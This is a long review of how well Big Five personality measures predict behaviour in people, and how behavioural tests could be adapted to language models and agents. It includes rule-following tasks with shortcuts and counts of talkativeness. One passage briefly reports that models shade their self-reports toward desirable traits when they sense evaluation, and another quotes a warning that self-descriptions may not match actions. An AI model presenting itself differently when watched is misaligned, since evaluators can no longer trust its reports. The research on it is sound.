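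The typical person's behavior varied more from one occasion to another than average behavior varied from person to person. It also varied as much as mood did, although most people think personality is more lasting than mood. Gori, Dewey and colleagues (2022), in *How Stable, Really?*, saw the same thing in two students they prompted about twice an hour for a week. Both students' ratings of their own personality changed at least as much as their ratings of their emotions.

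But when Fleeson averaged each person's ratings within one week and compared them with the averages from another week, the correlations were typically around .9. He concluded that both sides of the dispute had been right, because traits predict a person's behavior poorly at a given moment but well over time.

The Spearman-Brown formula connects the two findings. In *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality States?*, a six-day study of more than 900 people, stable differences between people made up 16% of the variation in momentary extraversion and 26% of the variation in momentary neuroticism and agreeableness. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites a similar range of 18% to 33%. This percentage is the reliability of a single rating, so the .20 in the worked example is realistic. If a single rating has a reliability of .16 to .26, the formula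 predicts that the average of 35 ratings, collected five times a day for a week, has a reliability of .87 to .92, almost exactly what Fleeson found.

How variable a trait looks depends partly on the wording of the prompts. In the six-day study, people varied most in extraversion and least in agreeableness. The researchers suspect this is because a person can easily move between "quiet" and "talkative" within an hour, while "distrustful" and "trusting" sound like lasting attitudes.

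Stable averages are useful for judging a questionnaire only if the questionnaire predicts them. *The Implications of Big Five Standing for the Distribution of Trait Manifestation in Behavior* (Fleeson and Gallagher, 2009) combined 15 experience-sampling studies, which together contained over 20,000 reports of behavior. Trait questionnaires correlated between .42 and .56 with people's average behavior, well above Mischel's limit, as expected from Epstein's argument.

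But as with act reports, participants supplied both the trait score and the record of behavior. Shchebetenko, in *Personality Reported*, argues that "I was talkative just now" is still a self-judgment in trait language, and that collecting many such reports produces a distribution of self-descriptions. He would put more weight on records defined without trait words, such as speaking turns or response times. Part of the .42 to .56 may therefore reflect agreement between people's general beliefs about themselves and their beliefs about how they were just behaving.

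The evidence is consistent with his worry. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports that researchers who replaced adjectives with checklists of specific behaviors found moderate links in younger people, but the link for agreeableness was only .13. In the audio recordings of daily life, extraversion correlated .20 with time spent talking, even though each participant's figure was an average over many clips. For observed behavior, .2 to .3 is therefore a safer benchmark than .5, even after a fair amount of averaging.

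### Agreeableness in economic games

Laboratory tasks let researchers observe behavior under controlled conditions and are easy to give to a language model. Economic games are the most widely used tasks for studying agreeableness. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money with another, who has to accept the division. In the Trust Game, one player sends money to a second, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Public Goods Game, everyone gains if all cooperate, but each player earns more by not cooperating.

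*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies of six such games, with 152,077 participants, and covered 8 broad and 43 narrow traits. Across all games, the traits' correlations with prosocial behavior ranged from −.18 to .26. Agreeableness therefore correlates at most .26 with how generously or cooperatively people play, even after correction for error in the questionnaires. More than half of the results were unpublished, so publication bias is unlikely to explain the size of these correlations.

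A smaller analysis, also titled *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Kline, Bankert and colleagues, 2019), pooled 15 experiments with nearly 2,500 observations. People higher in agreeableness or openness behaved more prosocially, while the other three traits made no significant difference. The result for openness complicates using generosity as a test of agreeableness alone.

Different parts of agreeableness may also matter in different games. According to *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, researchers have repeatedly linked fair splits in the Dictator Game to politeness, which covers respect for others and restraint from taking advantage of them. A fair split may therefore reflect politeness more than warmth.

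Thielmann and colleagues explain such differences by what each game allows a player to do. A trait can influence behavior only if the situation provides an opportunity to express it, which they call an affordance. For example, a person's general trust in others shouldn't affect how much they give in the Dictator Game, where the recipient can't respond, but it should affect the first move in the Trust Game, where the player's outcome depends on what a stranger does next. The main affordance across the six games was the chance to exploit someone, and most of the traits that predicted behavior were related to whether people take that chance.

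Chance error explains little of the weakness of these correlations. When people play the same game again, their behavior has a reliability of about .70 to .80, far higher than that of behavior in a single moment of everyday life. Correcting the correlation of .26 for this unreliability, by dividing it by the square root of .75, raises it only to .30. Behavior in one game correlates about .40 with behavior in another, so a good deal of what each game measures is specific to that game. Averaging six different games would therefore be more useful than repeating the Dictator Game twenty times, which would mostly give a very precise measure of how someone plays that game. If the games correlate at .40, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the six-game average a reliability of .80 as a measure of what they have in common.

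### Risk-taking and self-control tasks

Scores on tasks that measure risk-taking and self-control are usually even less closely related to questionnaire scores. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a participant earns money with each pump of a simulated balloon and loses that money if the balloon bursts. Lauriola, Panno and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Differences in Risky Decision Making*, found that people who described themselves as sensation-seeking pumped slightly more (a correlation of .14), as did those who described themselves as impulsive (.10). Neither trait is one of the Big Five, but psychologists usually associate them with high extraversion and low conscientiousness.

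Choices between lotteries are another common measure of risk-taking. Thielmann and colleagues included other behavioral measures of personality in their analysis but excluded lottery choices because earlier research suggested that these reflect a temporary state rather than a stable trait. A single lottery choice would be weak evidence that a trained model is bold or cautious.

Self-control tasks typically ask people to suppress an automatic response. In the Stroop task, for instance, participants name the ink color of a word that spells a different color, and the score is how much the mismatch slows them down. *A Meta-Analysis of the Convergent Validity of Self-Control Measures* (Duckworth and Kern, 2011) combined 282 samples and found that self-report questionnaires correlated .50 with each other. The tasks correlated only .10 with the questionnaires and .15 with each other, so it is unclear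 whether they all measure the same thing.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018) offer one explanation in *The Reliability Paradox*. They had people repeat seven classic tasks some weeks apart and found reliabilities from about 0 to .82, with most of them too low for comparing individuals. The reason lies in how reliability works:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variation between people}}{\text{variation between people} + \text{error}}$$

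Experimenters prefer tasks that produce the same effect in nearly everyone, and the Stroop task became a classic because almost everyone slows down. But when people hardly differ on a task, its reliability tends to be low, because reliability is the variance between people divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If both variances are 100, the reliability is .50. If a better-designed experiment makes people respond more alike and cuts the variance between them to 25, the reliability falls to .20, even though the average effect is as solid as before.

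Unreliable measurement can't fully explain these weak correlations. If a questionnaire has a reliability of .80 and a task has a reliability of .50, an observed correlation of .10 corresponds to a true correlation of only .16. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) suggest another reason in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* A questionnaire asks how people usually behave across many situations in which they pursue their own goals, while a task records how well they perform for a few minutes under instructions, when most of them are trying hard. Someone who can resist distraction for ten minutes in a laboratory may still spend most evenings avoiding work.

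This difference between typical and best performance also matters for models. A short, clearly specified test shows what a model can do when told to, while conscientiousness is more about what it does when nobody has spelled out the requirement. When a task correlates only weakly with a questionnaire, we can't tell from the correlation which of the two is wrong. But if people's scores on a task are unrelated to their conscientiousness, a trained model's failure on the same task is poor evidence that the training failed.

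### Job performance and other life outcomes

Life outcomes reflect behavior averaged over more occasions than experiments can cover. A supervisor's rating reflects months of work, and a school grade reflects many assignments. Conscientiousness is the Big Five trait most consistently related to job performance. Barrick and Mount (1991) combined 117 studies in *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance* and found an average correlation of .13 between the two. Correcting for measurement error and for the narrow range of people who hold a given job raised it to .22, and the figure was similar for professionals, police, managers, salespeople and skilled workers.

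The correlation may be only .22 because good work also depends on ability, training and the quality of the equipment. Months of observation remove chance variation, but not the effects of these other causes. Supervisors also reward things that have little to do with being organized or dependable. A software agent's record of completed jobs has the same drawback, because a capable model may finish more jobs than a weaker but more conscientious one.

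Published links between traits and life outcomes have mostly replicated, whereas some findings about words and everyday sounds replicated poorly. In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, Soto (2019) tested 78 trait-outcome links using preregistered plans and large samples (median 1,504 people). Of the attempts, 87% gave a significant result in the expected direction, although the effects were typically 77% as strong as the original ones. An original correlation of .25 would thus shrink to about .19.

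This is a good record compared with much of psychology, and it makes life outcomes the best-established part of the human benchmark. However, Soto's participants answered surveys, so many of the outcomes were again self-reported. The project shows more clearly that the links are real and repeatable than how strongly traits predict behavior observed by others.

### Why narrow measures predict specific acts better

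Only some facets of conscientiousness help predict a behavior such as handing in an expense report by Friday, and questionnaire items about the other facets make the prediction less accurate. Funder describes a series of measures that runs from sociability to social skill to social skill at leading a business meeting. He writes that prediction improves almost by definition as the measure gets closer to the behavior being predicted.

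In Elleman's comparison, the advantage of items about specific acts over ordinary personality items depended on the outcome. The act items predicted smoking far better, as shown earlier, but they were only slightly better for emergency room visits (.24 versus .19) and about equal for body mass index (.44 versus .42). Ordinary items were slightly better for general health (.48 versus .46). Questions about behavior help most when the outcome is itself a habit. In economic games, Thielmann and colleagues found that both broad and narrow traits could account for prosocial behavior, so narrow measures don't automatically predict better there either.

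The theory of planned behavior, developed by the psychologist Icek Ajzen, holds that the best predictor of a deliberate act is the intention to perform it. The intention depends on the person's attitude toward the act, what they think others expect and how much control they believe they have. Questions measuring these factors must specify the same action, target, setting and timing as the behavior being predicted. To predict exercise, a researcher would ask whether someone intends to go to the gym three times a week over the next month, rather than whether they value health.

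*Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) reviewed 185 studies of the theory. Intentions correlated about .47 with later behavior, more than twice the corrected figure for conscientiousness and job performance. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of intentions, because participants in many of these studies reported their own behavior. The theory explained 31% of the variation in self-reported behavior and 21% of the variation in behavior that researchers observed or took from objective records. Even the lower figure corresponds to a correlation of about .46 for the theory's predictors together, so a matched question still predicts a particular act much better than a broad trait score does.

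The drawback of a narrow measure is that it explains less. In Funder's example, concluding that someone who dominates business meetings has a tendency to dominate business meetings adds almost nothing to what people have already seen. Inferring that someone with many friends is extraverted, however, leads to new predictions, such as that they will be energetic and like loud music. Those predictions are worth testing because they may well be wrong.

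Researchers face the same choice when they question a model. Asking it whether it will run the tests before submitting code probably predicts that behavior better than a conscientiousness questionnaire does. But an accurate answer supports a claim about only one habit, and a developer who trained the model to be conscientious wanted it to have many habits that nobody thought to ask about.

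## Which human behaviors a text-only model can show

A language model produces only text. Software can treat some of that text as commands, so a model with tools can search the web, edit files or run programs, but it still has no body or leisure time. Many behaviors that correlate with the Big Five in people are therefore useless as tests of a trained model, and others must be adapted first.

### Four groups of acts

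In 2008, Church, Katigbak and colleagues published a checklist of 50 everyday behaviors, ten for each Big Five trait. Good Medicine's *big five daily behaviour questionnaire* reprints it. Each evening, people mark which behaviors apply to their day, where they were and who was with them. In the original study, 68 Americans and 80 Filipinos reported their behavior for about 30 days, and their Big Five scores predicted it in both countries.

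About ten of the 50 items, such as "Felt sad" and "Felt someone betrayed my trust", describe inner states rather than acts. Only a model's own report could show whether it had them, so a behavioral test has to leave them out. This affects some traits more than others. According to *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, neuroticism and openness consist largely of thoughts and feelings, extraversion and conscientiousness consist more of behavior, and agreeableness is a mixture of both.

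The remaining behaviors differ in what a model would need to perform them. Some are complete once written. A message that criticizes a colleague is criticism whoever wrote it, and the same is true of asking a question, complaining or conceding a point.

Other acts require tools. If software carries out its commands, a model can plan a job, check its finished work or keep to a rule about which files it may open. These acts leave a log, so a researcher doesn't have to rely on the model's account of what it did.

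A text-only model can show another group of behaviors only in stories. For example, it can decide that a character lends a friend $200, but no real money is lent. Lending is informative about a person mostly because the lender gives up money, so a choice of this kind is closer to a questionnaire answer than to an act.

Finally, some acts have no counterpart in text. *Act-frequency signatures of the Big Five* reports that singing in the shower is among the most robust correlates of agreeableness. An agreeable model might well say that it would sing in the shower, but the answer would show only that it had learned the association or tended to sound cheerful. A story about lending money at least preserves the reason for the act, which is to help someone at a cost to oneself, but a story about singing in the shower can't do the same because nobody knows the reason for the singing.

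The table places fifteen documented acts in these groups.

| What a model can do | Human act | Trait in people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perform it in writing | Expressing one's own opinion | High extraversion | Good Medicine |
| Perform it in writing | Telling dirty jokes | High extraversion | *Act-frequency signatures of the Big Five* |
| Perform it in writing | Discussing an issue from all points of view | High openness | Good Medicine |
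| Perform it in writing | Criticizing someone | Low agreeableness | Good Medicine |
| Perform it with tools | Checking every detail of a completed task | High conscientiousness | Good Medicine |
| Perform it with tools | Leaving things out after a project | Low conscientiousness | Good Medicine |
| Perform it with tools | Breaking the rules of a game | Low conscientiousness, low agreeableness | *Sex dimorphic cortical brain volumes associated with antisocial behavior in young adults* |
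| Perform it with tools | Deciding without consulting the others involved | Low agreeableness | Good Medicine |
| Choose it in a story | Arriving on time for a meeting | High agreeableness (marginal) | Buss and Craik |
| Choose it in a story | Hugging someone | High extraversion | Good Medicine |
| Choose it in a story | Going out to socialize | High extraversion | Good Medicine |
| Choose it in a story | Skipping class or work on a whim | Low conscientiousness | Good Medicine |
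| Nothing comparable | Singing in the shower | High agreeableness | *Act-frequency signatures of the Big Five* |
| Nothing comparable | Putting one's clothes neatly away | High conscientiousness | Good Medicine |
| Nothing comparable | Yawning | Low openness | Tackman and colleagues |

The placement depends on the equipment as well as the act. Punctuality is a story choice for a chatbot, but a model that has a clock and a list of jobs can start the nine o'clock report at nine or at half past. (If a scheduler wakes the model at nine, the punctuality belongs to the scheduler.)

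Translating a human act into a model's act also takes an argument, because two acts can look alike without expressing the same trait. Leaving temporary files behind is the natural counterpart of leaving things out after a project, but it is weaker evidence of a trait. People dislike tidying, so it is informative when they do it anyway, while a model can delete its temporary files with one short command. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026), a study of personality-related activity inside a model, draws on Gordon Allport's idea that responses are functionally equivalent if they look different but express the same tendency. For example, an agreeable person may reassure someone in one situation and accept a compromise in another. One act can also express different tendencies in different contexts. A good translation therefore keeps the function of the act, even if its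 surface changes.

### Traits rewritten for chatbots

Another way to deal with behaviors a text-only model cannot show is to redefine the traits. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) did this for conversational agents in *The Artificial Personality Model*. Their model initially had extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness from the Big Five, plus four other dimensions: humor, honesty, artificiality and serviceability (later "service orientation"). The model omits neuroticism and openness because experts in an earlier study considered them less relevant to chatbots. Users, not the chatbot itself, give the ratings.

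Conscientiousness changed most visibly. Dregger and colleagues define responsibility as reliably fulfilling obligations and following instructions, with items such as "The system keeps its agreements." They replace organization, because items like "keeps things neat and tidy" don't transfer to a chatbot, with action orientation, or how efficiently the system carries out the user's decisions. *New wine in an old bottle?*, a study of how conscientiousness relates to grit, reports that organization is the facet of human conscientiousness that overlaps least with the other four traits, so dropping it is quite a loss. The remaining facets are largely about doing what the user says, which in people could just as well be agreeableness.

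The trust facet moved in a similar direction. One of its items is "The system believes everything the user says," which most people would call gullible in a friend.

Three experiments with 395 German-speaking participants in total tested the questionnaire. In one, 172 people asked GPT-4o for film recommendations, and the chatbot's style of humor varied. In another, 88 people watched a video of a chatbot handling a parcel return, and its service orientation varied. In the third, 135 people worked with GPT-4o-mini to decide whether emails were phishing attempts, and the chatbot varied in how machine-like it sounded. Dregger and colleagues then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that users tend to rate alike. If conscientiousness is a real dimension of how people perceive chatbots, its items should form such a group.

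A conscientiousness factor appeared in the film experiment but not in the phishing experiment, and the parcel experiment had too few participants for a stable result. Agreeableness appeared in both the film and phishing experiments. Extraversion appeared in neither, and only its "positive energy" items remained, as part of agreeableness. Dregger and colleagues also found an unplanned factor for manipulative and controlling behavior, which they named Machiavellianism.

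Participants in the phishing experiment also rated the chatbot on a short form of the BFI-2, an ordinary human questionnaire, which did worse than the new one. Internal consistency, the degree to which items on one scale agree, ranged from .25 for extraversion to .53 for openness, which is far too low to use, and the items didn't group into anything like the Big Five. Participants also rejected its items as unsuitable more often, an average of 31 times per item compared with about 20 for the new questionnaire.

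It is too early to conclude that chatbots have no extraversion. None of the three experiments deliberately varied extraversion or conscientiousness, and a factor is hard to find when the chatbots barely differ on it. Samples of 172 and 135 are also small for questionnaires of about 90 items. The more useful lesson for behavioral testing is that some of the new items also reflect ability. Dregger and colleagues want to measure only tendencies, so they excluded skill at humor. They also set aside a "cognitive flexibility" factor. Yet service orientation includes "The system interacts without errors", and action orientation includes managing complex requests. A more capable model would score higher on both without any change in its disposition.

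### Situations that leave room for a trait

A situation reveals a trait only if it contains cues relevant to that trait and leaves people free to respond in different ways. Psychologists call this principle trait activation. For example, almost everyone would stop at a red light with a police car behind them, so stopping there is weak evidence of conscientiousness. The affordances that Thielmann and colleagues describe in economic games are an instance of the same principle. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* gives the example of someone who thinks in an open-minded way but has no opportunity to act accordingly.

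A model's instructions can remove this freedom. If the prompt includes "check your work twice", checking shows obedience. The task format can also remove it. The phishing chatbot had to follow a fixed decision tree, which gave it few chances to be sociable or assertive. This may partly explain why no extraversion factor appeared.

Earlier training can also determine a model's response in advance. In the parcel experiment, the control version used answers from GPT-4o with no personality instructions. Participants rated its helpfulness at 4.28 and its professionalism at 4.36. The version designed for high service orientation scored 4.23 and 4.28, no better than the control, while the low version scored only 2.20 and 2.37. The default answers were already so polite and helpful that they left little room for higher ratings. A test of agreeableness based on polite small talk would probably also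 detect a model trained to be rude but miss one trained to be kinder than usual.

Before testing the trained model, researchers can check whether a task leaves room for training to change the behavior. They run the original model on the task, say, 100 times and count how often it shows the behavior. If it checks its work in 98 runs, training can add at most two. The variance of a yes-or-no behavior is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of runs that show it. This is .02 at 98% and .25 at 50%, so a task leaves the most room when the original model shows the behavior about half the time. It also helps to ask a few people whether both responses would be acceptable. If they agree that one is a mistake, the task measures competence rather than personality.

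With a similar aim, Zhang and colleagues started from a collection of everyday situations and kept those that a language model and then human experts judged relevant to each trait. For each situation, they generated a high-trait and a low-trait reaction that begin with the same description of the circumstances. They then sampled 500 pairs per trait, spread evenly over six facets. Writing the pairs is also a useful check on the situations, because if nobody can think of a believable low-trait reaction, the situation probably doesn't allow one.

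A good set of tests also needs situations in which the trait should not show. Dregger and colleagues found that a chatbot instructed to be humorous put a joke into nearly every reply. Funny people don't do this, and a test that only invited jokes would not have shown the difference.

### Candidate tasks

The tasks below are suggested ways to apply these requirements to acts from the human research, and they have not been validated as tests. For the checklist acts, the human evidence is about the ten-item score for each trait, so any single item is weak evidence of that trait.

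| Trait | Task | What is counted | Human finding | Likeliest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Chat in which a short answer is enough | Extra topics and unrequested messages | Extraverts talk more (Tackman and colleagues) | Training that favors long answers |
| Extraversion | Group planning with several other agents and no appointed leader | Runs in which the model offers to coordinate before anyone asks | "Took the lead in organizing a project or activity" (Good Medicine) | Default helpfulness |
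| Agreeableness | Message to a partner whose mistake has cost the model an hour's work | Criticism of the partner, as opposed to the mistake | "Criticized someone", reversed (Good Medicine) | Default politeness |
| Agreeableness | Change to a shared document while the co-authors are reachable | Runs in which the model asks them first | "Made a decision without consulting the others involved", reversed (Good Medicine) | General caution about changing files |
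| Conscientiousness | Long data-entry job with no instruction to check it | Entries the model reopens and compares with the original | "Checked out every detail on a task I completed" (Good Medicine) | Habits from training on programming tasks |
| Conscientiousness | Dull job with a rule and a tempting shortcut | Items handled according to the rule | Rule-breaking goes with low industriousness and organization (*Sex dimorphic cortical brain volumes associated with antisocial behavior in young adults*) | Skill at following instructions |
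| Neuroticism | Progress report after a tool has failed repeatedly | Complaints and self-criticism | Neurotic people complain more (Tackman and colleagues) | Trained habit of apologizing |
| Openness | Ten free choices of what to read next | Subjects unlike those already chosen | "Tried out a new activity for the sake of doing something different" (Good Medicine) | Randomness in how the model picks words |
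| Openness | Request for an opinion on a disputed question | Distinct positions the model takes seriously | "Discussed an issue from all points of view" (Good Medicine) | Training toward balanced answers |

Several of the rival explanations come from assistant training, which pushes a language model toward politeness, balance and helpfulness. In a person, these would look like agreeableness, openness and perhaps conscientiousness. Training can also hide a trait. There is good evidence that telling dirty jokes is linked to extraversion in people, but many assistants decline crude requests, so a model may fail to tell one for reasons unrelated to introversion.

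### Talkativeness

Extraverts talk more, so a researcher checking whether extraversion training had worked on a model would probably start by counting the words in its replies. A program can do this quickly and without a judge.

Word count measures something different in a chatbot than in a person. A person's total for the day depends on how often they start talking, how readily they join in and how long they speak each time. A chatbot usually gets one turn after each message from the user. It can't start a conversation or fall silent, so only the length of its replies can vary. That resembles the length of a piece of writing, which is almost unrelated to extraversion in people.

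Length limits further distort the word count. If one model would naturally write 150 words and another 300, but the software cuts every reply off at 100, both replies are 100 words long and the difference disappears. Deployed assistants often have a standing instruction to be concise, which has a similar effect.

The prompt affects the length of a response even more. Anyone needs several paragraphs to explain how a bill becomes law but only one word to name the capital of Peru, so in a mixture of such prompts, most of the variation in length comes from the prompts themselves. A researcher can give every model the same prompts, but if they all require long explanations, even a reserved model has to write at length.

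The hardest distortion to remove comes from training on preferred answers. People and automatic judges who compare two answers tend to favor the longer one, so a model trained on their choices learns to write more, whatever its personality. Direct preference optimization toward extraversion can lengthen replies further if the chosen replies are longer than the rejected ones. There is also some evidence that length in models is separate from sociability. Dregger and colleagues report that Contreras (2026), who derived personality factors from the models' own answers, found verbosity to be a distinct factor from boldness and responsiveness.

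A better measure lets the model choose between saying more and stopping. The user asks a question that one sentence can answer, such as which of two trains arrives earlier, and says that a short or a chatty reply is equally welcome. After each message, the model can either send another or end its turn. Each message is limited to 40 words, so a talkative model has to send more messages to say more. The researcher counts the messages beyond the one that answers the question, and the topics that the user didn't raise and the answer doesn't need. Warnings and offers of further help don't count, because assistants add them routinely.

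The following invented figures show how the two approaches could disagree. Four models each answer 200 ordinary questions, with and without a 100-word limit, and then have 200 conversations of the kind just described.

| Model (invented data) | Words per ordinary reply | Words with a 100-word limit | Extra topics per conversation | Conversations with an unrequested message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
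| Original model | 180 | 96 | 0.4 | 6% |
| Control adapter | 236 | 98 | 0.4 | 7% |
| Extraversion adapter | 240 | 98 | 1.1 | 31% |
| Model trained only on long answers | 310 | 99 | 0.5 | 8% |

Compared with the original model, the extraversion adapter adds 60 words per reply and the control adapter, which has no target trait, adds 56, so only four of the extra words can be attributed to extraversion. The model trained on long answers is the most talkative, although it was not trained to be sociable. With the 100-word limit, the four models are indistinguishable.

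The extraversion adapter, however, sends an extra message in 31% of conversations, compared with 7% for the control. With 200 conversations each, the standard error of that difference is about 4 percentage points, so the 24-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Even this measure of talkativeness requires attention to content. Neurotic people also talk more, so a coder should note whether the additional messages contain jokes or express worry about something like missing a train. A model trained for openness might add topics out of something like curiosity. If a user writes "one word please, I'm driving", a sensible extravert would give one word. A model that keeps chatting is ignoring the instruction, and this shouldn't be counted as talkativeness.

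### Rule-following

*Conscientiousness*, Roberts's introduction to the trait, includes being "rule abiding" in its definition. The usual test of this in models would be to give them many explicit instructions, such as "answer in exactly three paragraphs", and count how many they satisfy, but a model can fail that test because it loses count. Some items on the daily checklist have the same flaw. For example, "Did poorly on an assignment or exam" counts against a person's conscientiousness, although hardworking people fail exams too.

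A test can separate care from skill only if the model is able to follow the rule and would save work by breaking it. Suppose a model must sort 40 customer complaints into categories, and is told to open and read each complaint before categorizing it. In the first version, the list shows only file numbers, so the model can't categorize a complaint without opening the file. This version measures how reliably the model can do the job as specified. In the second, the list also shows subject lines such as "Late delivery", so the model can guess the category without opening the file. The tool log records which files it opened.

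In an invented example, Model A handles 98% of complaints correctly under the rule in the first version and 60% in the second, where a shortcut is available. Model B handles 80% and 78% correctly. A is more skilled and would score higher on an ordinary instruction-following test, but it keeps only 61% of its performance (60 divided by 98) when the shortcut appears, while B keeps 98%. If the developer had trained B to be conscientious, its lower raw score in the first version would not suggest that the training had failed. The ratio assumes that the two versions are equally difficult apart from the shortcut, so they should use the same or closely matched complaints.

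Trait activation applies here too. A rule in capital letters, with a warning that violations will be logged, leaves the model about as little freedom as people have in the police car example. So the rule should appear once, in an ordinary tone, among the other instructions. Comparing the versions would also reveal a problem with attention, because a model with that problem would overlook the rule in the first version as well.

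Keeping the rule could still reflect a wish to please more than a sense of duty. The redefined responsibility facet can't distinguish the two, since following the user's instructions counts toward it either way. To separate them, the company that runs the system could set the rule, and the user could remark halfway through that the subject lines are probably good enough. An agreeable model might then stop opening the files, while a conscientious one would be more likely to keep opening them or ask whether the rule still holds.

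## Written output as the behavioral criterion

Researchers can treat whatever a model writes as its behavior and score the text for personality, which is simpler than setting up tasks with shortcuts and tool logs. The scorer can be a person, a second language model or a program trained on people's writing. Scoring text avoids relying on the model's statements about itself, which are easily distorted. According to research cited in *The Personality Trap* (2026), models shift their Big Five answers toward socially desirable traits once they can infer that someone is evaluating them.

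### Social media posts written to a prompt

*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, published by Serapio-García and colleagues in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025 after a 2023 preprint, covers 18 models. It tested criterion validity only by comparing questionnaires with other questionnaires, such as agreeableness scores with aggression scores. Larger models trained to follow instructions generally did well, while most base models, which have only learned to continue text, failed.

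In Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model, conscientiousness correlated .74 with valuing achievement. But a model that has learned that "hardworking" and "achievement" go together can produce this correlation without behaving conscientiously. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledged the risk of common method bias, in which two scores agree because the same kind of test produced both, and added a writing task to address it. That task is the only part of their study that comes close to measuring behavior.

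The writing task reused the prompts that had set the models' trait levels for the questionnaire. Each of the 2,250 prompts combined one of 50 short biographies with adjectives for one trait at one of nine levels. One prompt for the lowest level of openness describes someone who is "extremely unimaginative" and "extremely socially conservative", and who likes to garden and bake pies.

Questionnaire scores followed these descriptions closely. GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at the lowest prompted level to 4.90 at the highest. Across the five traits, its scores had an average rank correlation of .97 with the prompted level.

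Four models then received the same descriptions and an instruction to write Facebook status updates as the person described, about work, family, free time and other topics. The planned totals were 225,000 updates from Flan-PaLM 540B and 1.125 million from each of the others. A program called Apply Magic Sauce, which predicts personality from social media posts, scored the text. Its developers trained it on a research dataset that was never public, so the language models can't have been trained on the same data.

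The questionnaire scores correlated .67 on average with the text scores, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. The prompted levels also correlated with the text scores, with averages ranging from .68 for Flan-PaLM 540B to .82 for GPT-4o. The weakest single correlation was .47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B.

Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire accurately captures the personality a model shows in later tasks. A correlation of .67 would be remarkable in people, but here the same prompts lie behind both scores. Let $r_{PQ}$ be the correlation between the prompted level and the questionnaire score, and $r_{PT}$ the correlation between the prompted level and the text score. If the two scores have nothing in common except the prompt, they should still correlate at about

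$$r_{QT} = r_{PQ}\,r_{PT}$$

For GPT-4o, this is .97 × .82, or .80, which is more than .67. (The comparison is rough, because the .67 is an average over four models and covers all 2,250 prompts, including those aimed at other traits.) A model that only followed the same description twice would therefore produce a correlation at least this high. The common cause of these models' posts and questionnaire answers is a paragraph that the researchers wrote, whereas in people it is presumably the trait that the questionnaire is meant to measure.

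A stricter test would compare only prompts with the same trait level. If the biographies that raised a model's extraversion score also made its posts more extraverted, the questionnaire would predict something the adjectives had not already determined. A trained model has no such paragraph in its prompt, but training material that contains both self-descriptions and replies in character could link its questionnaire scores to the scores of its writing in the same way.

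Status updates are also largely autobiographical. In one sample written for extremely low conscientiousness, the narrator wakes from a four-hour nap, needs a job and plays video games all day, all of which is invented. For conscientiousness, then, the posts are mostly self-report in the form of a story. They come fairly close to behavior for agreeableness and neuroticism, because writing a swear word or a complaint is itself swearing or complaining.

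In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still act aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts.

### Two agents in conversation

A conversation at least requires a model to respond to someone. In *FATE-5*, two agents with independent random targets on all five traits talked for ten turns. Each topic was meant to bring out a particular trait: travel and music for openness, daily habits and personal goals for conscientiousness, making friends and social events for extraversion, a disagreement with a friend and helping a stranger for agreeableness, and a setback and a stressful deadline for neuroticism. An evaluator then picked the agent that showed more of the trait.

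Guessing would be right half the time, and a perfect score is not achievable because some pairs have nearly equal targets. If targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, about one pair in five differs by less than 10 points.

The researchers' method turns the five target scores into a soft prompt, which consists of learned vectors placed in front of the text. They trained it on about 46,000 examples of dialogue and online comments and on questionnaire answers calculated from the targets, then used DPO to make the dialogue more natural. They compared it with a written prompt containing the scores, with activation steering, and with two trained alternatives, PsychAdapter and DPG. PsychAdapter adds learned vectors to the model's middle layers, and DPG generates a small adapter from the scores.

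The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. Three language models judged 100 dialogues per method, and 59 people judged ten dialogues per method. The human judges saw a description such as "outgoing, talkative and energetic" instead of the trait's name. The last two columns come from conversationally worded questionnaires held out of training.

| Method | Correct picks, model judges | Correct picks, people | Naturalness (0–100), people | Correlation of target and questionnaire score | Questionnaire error (0–100) |
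|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 63.7% | 73.3% | 74.4 | .93 | 20.7 |
| Activation steering | 77.3% | 78.5% | 20.2 | .45 | 28.8 |
| PsychAdapter | 77.0% | 71.2% | 53.6 | .67 | 28.8 |
| DPG | 66.7% | 69.9% | 66.2 | .74 | 28.5 |
| FATE-5 | 75.3% | 78.7% | 67.8 | .99 | 10.5 |

Each human figure is based on only ten dialogues, so the gaps in that column are weak evidence of a difference between the methods. Still, people could usually tell the agents apart, since every method scored well above 50%.

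The dialogue and questionnaire results often disagree. Steering produced differences that people could recognize, but its questionnaire error of 28.8 is about what a model would get by answering at the midpoint every time (28.9). On another model, OLMo-2-13B, the written prompt did better on the questionnaire and steering did better in dialogue. When the model had to answer with a single digit, the correlation between target and questionnaire score was .94 for the written prompt and .39 for steering. In dialogue, the judges picked the right agent 51.3% of the time with the written prompt and 80.3% of the time with steering. A developer choosing between the two by that questionnaire alone would have picked the written prompt, even though its effect was barely detectable in conversation.

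FATE-5 did well on both tests, with accuracies of 76.3% and 72.7% on the other two models and questionnaire correlations of .97 to .99 on all three. The questionnaire correlations overstate its performance, because it was the only method trained on questionnaire answers, including answers to the original BFI, and one of the two test questionnaires was the BFI-2.

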